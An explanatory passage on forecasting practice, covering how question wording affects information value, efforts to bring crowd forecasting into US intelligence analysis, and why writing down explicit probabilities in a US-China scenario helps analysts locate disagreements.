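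Small differences in wording had large effects on how much a question revealed. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, two models wrote questions to help predict whether any of the jewels would be returned. One model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the other's was whether police would both arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the odds by 0.135 bits. When charges followed four days later, traders had already adjusted, and the odds moved by only 0.002 bits. An indicator of US-China relations can become less informative in the same way. A question about when new tariffs take effect may reveal little if everyone has known about them for months.

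### Forecasts in intelligence analysis

American intelligence agencies have paid for much of the research on crowd forecasting but have struggled to use it in their own reports, according to *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Perry World House (2022), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed current and former officials and recommended that the agencies state probabilities as percentages and run a forecasting platform from a central office.

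RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as a supplement to techniques that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming, in which analysts argue an adversary's side.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint RAND and Metaculus paper by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a fuller procedure. It breaks scenarios down into drivers and observable signals, much as CSET did, but filters the resulting questions by value of information. It also calls for revisiting the scenarios as forecasts change and reconsidering them when an answer contradicts a key assumption. CSET's scenarios would have benefited from such a revision after ChatGPT appeared, because their account of where an AI boom would come from had become outdated. RAND's forecasting program has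 closed, so another organization would have to run the procedure.

Tetlock (2011), in *Expert Judgment in Early Warnings of Mass Violence*, suggested that subject specialists supply the inputs and specialists in method combine them. That division of labor would suit this work. A China expert could estimate how likely new chip controls are in each scenario, and someone else could do the multiplication and check for double counting.

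### Are the probabilities just invented?

Analysts have to guess how likely record trade would be in a scenario that may never happen, and a result such as 73 percent can look more scientific than the guesses behind it. But an analyst who says that record trade "suggests" better relations is also guessing how often the two go together. Writing the guess down lets other people see and dispute it.

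Suppose one analyst accepts all the figures in the main example and arrives at 73 percent for the Tense scenario. A colleague accepts all but one, giving record trade a 60 percent chance in the Tense scenario instead of 30 percent, and arrives at 84 percent. The entire difference comes from that one number. They can discuss it by looking at cases such as 2022, when trade hit a record in the same year as the chip controls, rather than arguing about China in general, as they might have without the numbers.

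The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI, using their stated probabilities to look for the source of the disagreement (summarized in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Page's interviews about the Pentagon and technology companies had shown a similar need, because experts who expected the same events sometimes drew opposite conclusions from them.

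Stated probabilities can still be wrong, and one outcome can't show whether 73 percent was a better estimate than 60. Analysts can score their forecasts on many of the smaller questions to learn whether events they call 60 percent likely happen about 60 percent of the time. According to the National Academies, Barbara Mellers of the Good Judgment Project has argued that intelligence agencies can't judge new tools or training without a numerical measure of accuracy.
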